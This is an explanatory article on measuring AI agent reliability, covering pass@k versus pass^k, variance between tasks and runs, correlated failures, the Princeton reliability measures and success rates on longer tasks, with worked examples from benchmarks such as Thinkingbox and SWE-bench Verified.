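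Estimating a success rate from milestones works only if every solution passes through the same milestones in the same order. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, with 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if it reached every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for all but one task. When they counted any correct final answer, as an evaluator normally would, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks. The estimates were consistently too low because the agents found solutions that skipped or reordered the milestones.

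The second shortcut uses a human expert. At each step the model proposes several actions, ranked by how probable the model considers them, and the expert picks the first one that looks helpful. If it is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

1 / [i(i + 1)]

Each step multiplies the estimate by at most 1/2, even when every action on the list would have worked, so ten trivial steps would reduce it to at most 1 in 1,024. In the experiments, these estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true success rates.

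Underestimation is the dangerous error here because it can make a harmful capability look out of reach. Partial progress is still useful as a warning. In AISI's network attack, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so AISI could see that Opus was getting halfway through an attack it never finished. But estimating the probability of finishing from those averages would require knowing how hard the remaining steps are, which only complete runs can show.

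## When tasks differ and runs are not independent

The bounds in the previous section apply to repeated, independent attempts at one task. A benchmark contains hundreds of tasks, some far easier than others, and its attempts often share a server, a prompt or a simulated customer. You can't calculate the chance of a streak from the average success rate over such attempts.

### Why a benchmark average cannot be raised to a power

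Suppose two agents each succeed on 50% of attempts across a benchmark. One has a 50% chance of success on every task. The other always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip on every task | 50% | 97% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| Certain on half, hopeless on half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the average to the fifth power gives 3.1%, which is correct for the coin-flip agent, but the correct figure for the other agent is sixteen times higher.

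This shortcut can only err on the low side. Let μ be the average of p over all tasks. For k of 2 or more, the curve p^k bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at μ:

p^k ≥ μ^k + kμ^(k−1) × (p − μ)

Averaging both sides over the tasks removes the last term, because p − μ averages to zero, so the average of p^k is at least μ^k. The two are equal only if p is the same on every task. The same argument for failures shows that pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − μ)^k, so differences between tasks bring pass@k and pass^k closer together. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share on which it ever succeeds.

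Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and varied on the rest. If each run on the varying third had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed five times in a row on 34% of these tasks, compared with 3% if every task were like that. Someone who needs one of these tasks done every day therefore needs to know which group it belongs to.

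### Two models with the same average

Results on the Thinkingbox benchmark show how different two agents with the same average can be. The newest version of Li and colleagues' paper reports results for 18 models on the benchmark's 507 tasks. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks always passed | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
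| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

If every task were equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, its pass^20 would be 0.5831^20, or about 0.002%. The reported figure is more than 20,000 times as high. Kimi-K3 has almost the same average success rate, but it passed only 68 tasks every time and failed only 31 every time.

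The pass^20 values come from the shortcut formula. The share of tasks passed on all twenty attempts is lower, at 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi. (For Claude Opus 5, the reported 47.53% equals 241/507, so that figure seems to come from the stricter count.)

Broken tasks explain few of Astra's persistent failures. Astra failed 147 tasks on every run and Kimi failed 31 on every run, so Kimi must have passed at least 116 of Astra's 147 at least once. Unless the grader made many mistakes, those 116 tasks are possible and Astra consistently gets them wrong.

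Kimi is the better choice for someone who can check the results and try again, while Astra is better for someone who has only one attempt but can learn in advance which tasks it handles. The type of work is some indication of whether an agent will succeed. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance tasks.

### Variance between tasks and between runs

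Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in a benchmark score. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population and runs each one N times. Let τ² be the variance of p between tasks, and w the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single run on a given task. The variance of the measured success rate is

τ²/M + w/(MN)

Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times. The measured average was 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 7.3 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the 400 runs as separate tasks would calculate a standard error of only 2.5 points.

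The Thinkingbox results are detailed enough to estimate both parts. Astra's published standard error is 2.03 points, so the variance of its measured success rates across tasks is 507 × 0.0203², or 0.209. With 20 runs per task, this gives

τ² + w/20 = 0.209

For a single attempt at a random task, the total variance is μ(1 − μ), so

τ² + w = 0.5831 × 0.4169 = 0.243

Solving the two equations gives τ² = 0.207 and w = 0.036. Differences between tasks therefore account for about 85% of the variance in Astra's results. The same calculation for Kimi gives τ² = 0.115 and w = 0.129, so differences between tasks account for slightly less than half.

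If an agent succeeds once on a randomly chosen task, its chance of succeeding again on that task is the average of p² divided by the average of p, or (μ² + τ²)/μ. This is about 94% for Astra and 77% for Kimi.

### More tasks or more repeats

With a fixed total number of runs, the second term of the variance formula stays the same however the evaluator divides the runs between tasks and repeats. Using more tasks and fewer repeats then always gives a more precise average. The table shows the standard error for agents with the same variances as Astra and Kimi.

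| Design | Total runs | Astra | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 20 runs each | 2,000 | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 tasks, 4 runs each | 2,000 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 run each | 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

For Astra, nineteen extra runs of each task barely improve the estimate. Running new tasks instead cuts the error by more than three quarters.

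New tasks cost money to write and check, however. If creating one costs as much as a runs, the total cost is M(a + N). Milletarì and Kundu leave the question of how to divide a budget to future work, but minimizing their variance formula for a fixed cost gives

N = √(a × w/τ²)

If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per task is about 4 for an agent like Astra and 11 for one like Kimi. Repeated runs are more useful when an agent's results vary more on the same task.

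This advice applies to estimating the average success rate. With one run per task, an evaluator can't tell the coin-flip agent from the one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, because both score about 50%. Estimating pass^k with the subset formula requires at least k runs per task.

Repeated runs can also reveal changes that don't show in the average. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B further training on similar tasks, which raised its average on Thinkingbox from 52% to 61%. Milletarì and Kundu found that pass@20 hardly changed, so the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The measured success rate rose on 69 of the 104 banking tasks but fell on 28. A company that depends on one of those 28 may prefer the old version, although some of the small drops are probably noise.

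### Comparing agents on the same benchmark

If the question is only which of two agents does better on this particular set of tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so the right way to get a more precise answer is to repeat the tasks. The number of repeats needed depends on how much the score varies between passes. In the SWE-bench Verified experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points across twelve setups, with a median of 1.5.

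Let σ be the standard deviation and Δ the true difference between two agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

16σ²/Δ²

passes through the benchmark for each agent. At the median σ, this is 9 passes to detect a difference of two points and 36 to detect a difference of one. Many published improvements are this small and come from a single pass.

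An agent's score would vary more between passes if every task were equally hard. One of the agents averaged 34.4%. If it had that same chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the measured value was 1.5. Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails add nothing to the variation between passes.

A difference between agents that persists over many passes may still disappear on other tasks. Thirty-six passes through SWE-bench Verified can show that one agent scores one percentage point higher on those 500 tasks, but they add no new tasks to the comparison.

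### Same task, new version or different task

A requirement of "five in a row" is incomplete unless it specifies what changes between attempts. Suppose the booking agent's 70% success rate is an average over many versions of the request. In two thirds of them, the new flight has free seats and the agent succeeds 95% of the time. In the rest, the flight is full and the agent has to find an alternative, and it succeeds 20% of the time.

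| The five attempts | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| A new random version each time | 17% |
| One random version, repeated | 52% |
| One version with free seats, repeated | 77% |
| One version with a full flight, repeated | 0.03% |
| A fixed set of three with free seats and two full | 3.4% |

If the evaluator draws a new random version of the request each time, every attempt has a 70% chance of success regardless of earlier results, so the chance of five successes in a row is exactly 0.7^5. Such a streak is evidence about the whole family of requests. An evaluator who instead repeats one version learns only about that version. If it involves a flight with free seats, the evaluator could record hundreds of successes without learning that the agent usually fails when the flight is full.

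On a fixed set of different tasks, the chance of a streak is the product of the individual success probabilities, so a single task that the agent always fails would reduce it to zero. This product is never higher than the average probability raised to the power k, so unequal difficulty makes a streak less likely here. The set of five averages 65%, and 0.65^5 is 12%, but the two hard versions reduce the true chance to 3.4%.

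The difference is large for current models. Astra has about a 7% chance of succeeding on five randomly chosen Thinkingbox tasks in a row. If it attempts one randomly chosen task five times, the chance of five successes is between 46% and 58%. A company that runs the same report every night needs reliability on a repeated task, while a help desk needs reliability across different tasks because every customer brings a different problem.

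### How shared causes make successes cluster

Testing conditions can vary between sessions, just as tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a faulty booking system makes every attempt fail in one test session out of ten. In the other sessions the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, so its long-run average is 81%. Five independent attempts at that average would all succeed 35% of the time. Five attempts in the same session all succeed 53% of the time, because if the system works for one of them, it works for all. Failures also cluster, with all five attempts failing in 10% of sessions, compared with 0.02% of the time if attempts were independent.

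Clustering greatly reduces how much a record proves. Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts in the same session, which is the variance of p between sessions divided by the total variance. When estimating the long-run average, n attempts in one session are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.47, so twenty attempts in one session are worth two attempts in separate sessions. No number of further attempts that day would be worth more than 2.1. If the evaluator instead makes one attempt in each of twenty sessions, all twenty count in full.

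A prompt can also be a shared cause. If the evaluator writes the instructions only once, even thousands of runs can't show how the agent would respond to a different wording. Every run also uses the same model version, so the results can't show how the agent will behave after the provider's next update. Running several copies of one model is a poor safeguard against its mistakes because the copies will often fail on the same requests.

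In Thinkingbox, a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays every customer. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of its replies for invented facts and contradictions. The two models flagged 6.3% of the replies, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined. The two models flagged 0.4% of replies in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 24% in those with GPT-5.2. The simulated customer's mistakes may therefore have lowered some models' scores more than others.

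In a trial run described in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), three models used up their free daily quotas after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. This shared cause of missing runs inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Two other models were unavailable for the whole run. For the main study, Khanal and colleagues replaced all five with paid services, most of which could switch between providers. Running the tasks in random order would also have helped, by spreading the missing runs across tasks of every length.

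### The Princeton reliability measures

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a group at Princeton University argues that reliability involves more than success rates. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and proposed twelve measures in four areas, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Area | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
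| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, or 1 − 4w. It is 0 for the coin-flip agent and 1 for an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails the rest. With the variances estimated earlier, Astra would score about 0.86 on Thinkingbox and Kimi about 0.48. Estimates from few runs per task are too high on average, because chance alone makes the runs of a task look alike. With five runs per task, the coin-flip agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

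The Princeton group found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The leading providers' models had similar scores, which suggests an industry-wide problem. The group considers consistency and predictability the most urgent areas for research.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, though the group says other weights may suit other uses. For example, taking the same actions every time matters when someone has to audit the agent but may be undesirable in creative work. The group left safety out of the average because a good overall score could hide a rare disaster. The group also did not test deliberate attacks.

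Consistency scores also call for caution because they can fall while an agent becomes more useful. An agent that fails every attempt at a task is perfectly consistent. If it improves to succeeding half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Some of the slow progress may therefore come from agents starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. At very high accuracy the effect reverses, because an agent that is right 95% of the time must have a consistency score of at least 0.81.

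### Longer tasks

Tasks also differ in length. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

| Human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
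| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 79.8% | 54.5% | 34.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B have almost equal single-attempt success rates (pass@1) on the shortest tasks but are 20 points apart on the longest, so a test on short tasks is a poor basis for choosing a model for long ones. The paper calls the decline on longer tasks a loss of reliability, but a fall in pass@1 does not show whether the models became more erratic or met more tasks they can never do.

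The type of work mattered more than task length alone. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average share of subtasks completed (weighted by importance) fell from 90% to 44% in software engineering but only from 74% to 71% in document processing. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes required only four to eight tool calls from an agent.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if each step failed independently. They treat a long task as four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 33% (0.758^4) for Qwen3 30B, but they measured 22%. However, eight of the ten models do better than this calculation predicts on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. The calculation also raises the average success rate across different tasks to the fourth power, so the correct baseline could be higher. It is therefore unclear from these results whether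 success declines faster than it would with independent errors.

Their explanation is that an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. However, their prediction assumes that a single failed step ruins the task, so later mistakes can't lower the success rate. Shared causes would raise it, for the same reason that they make streaks more common. If success really does fall faster, a likelier explanation is that steps are harder in long tasks, for example because the agent has more earlier work to keep track of.

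This affects their advice to split long tasks into short ones. They estimate that splitting would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But if a task is split into four independent parts that must all succeed, the rate is 0.929^4, or 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% for the whole task. If a perfect check detects every failed part and the agent retries each one once, the rate rises to 98%.
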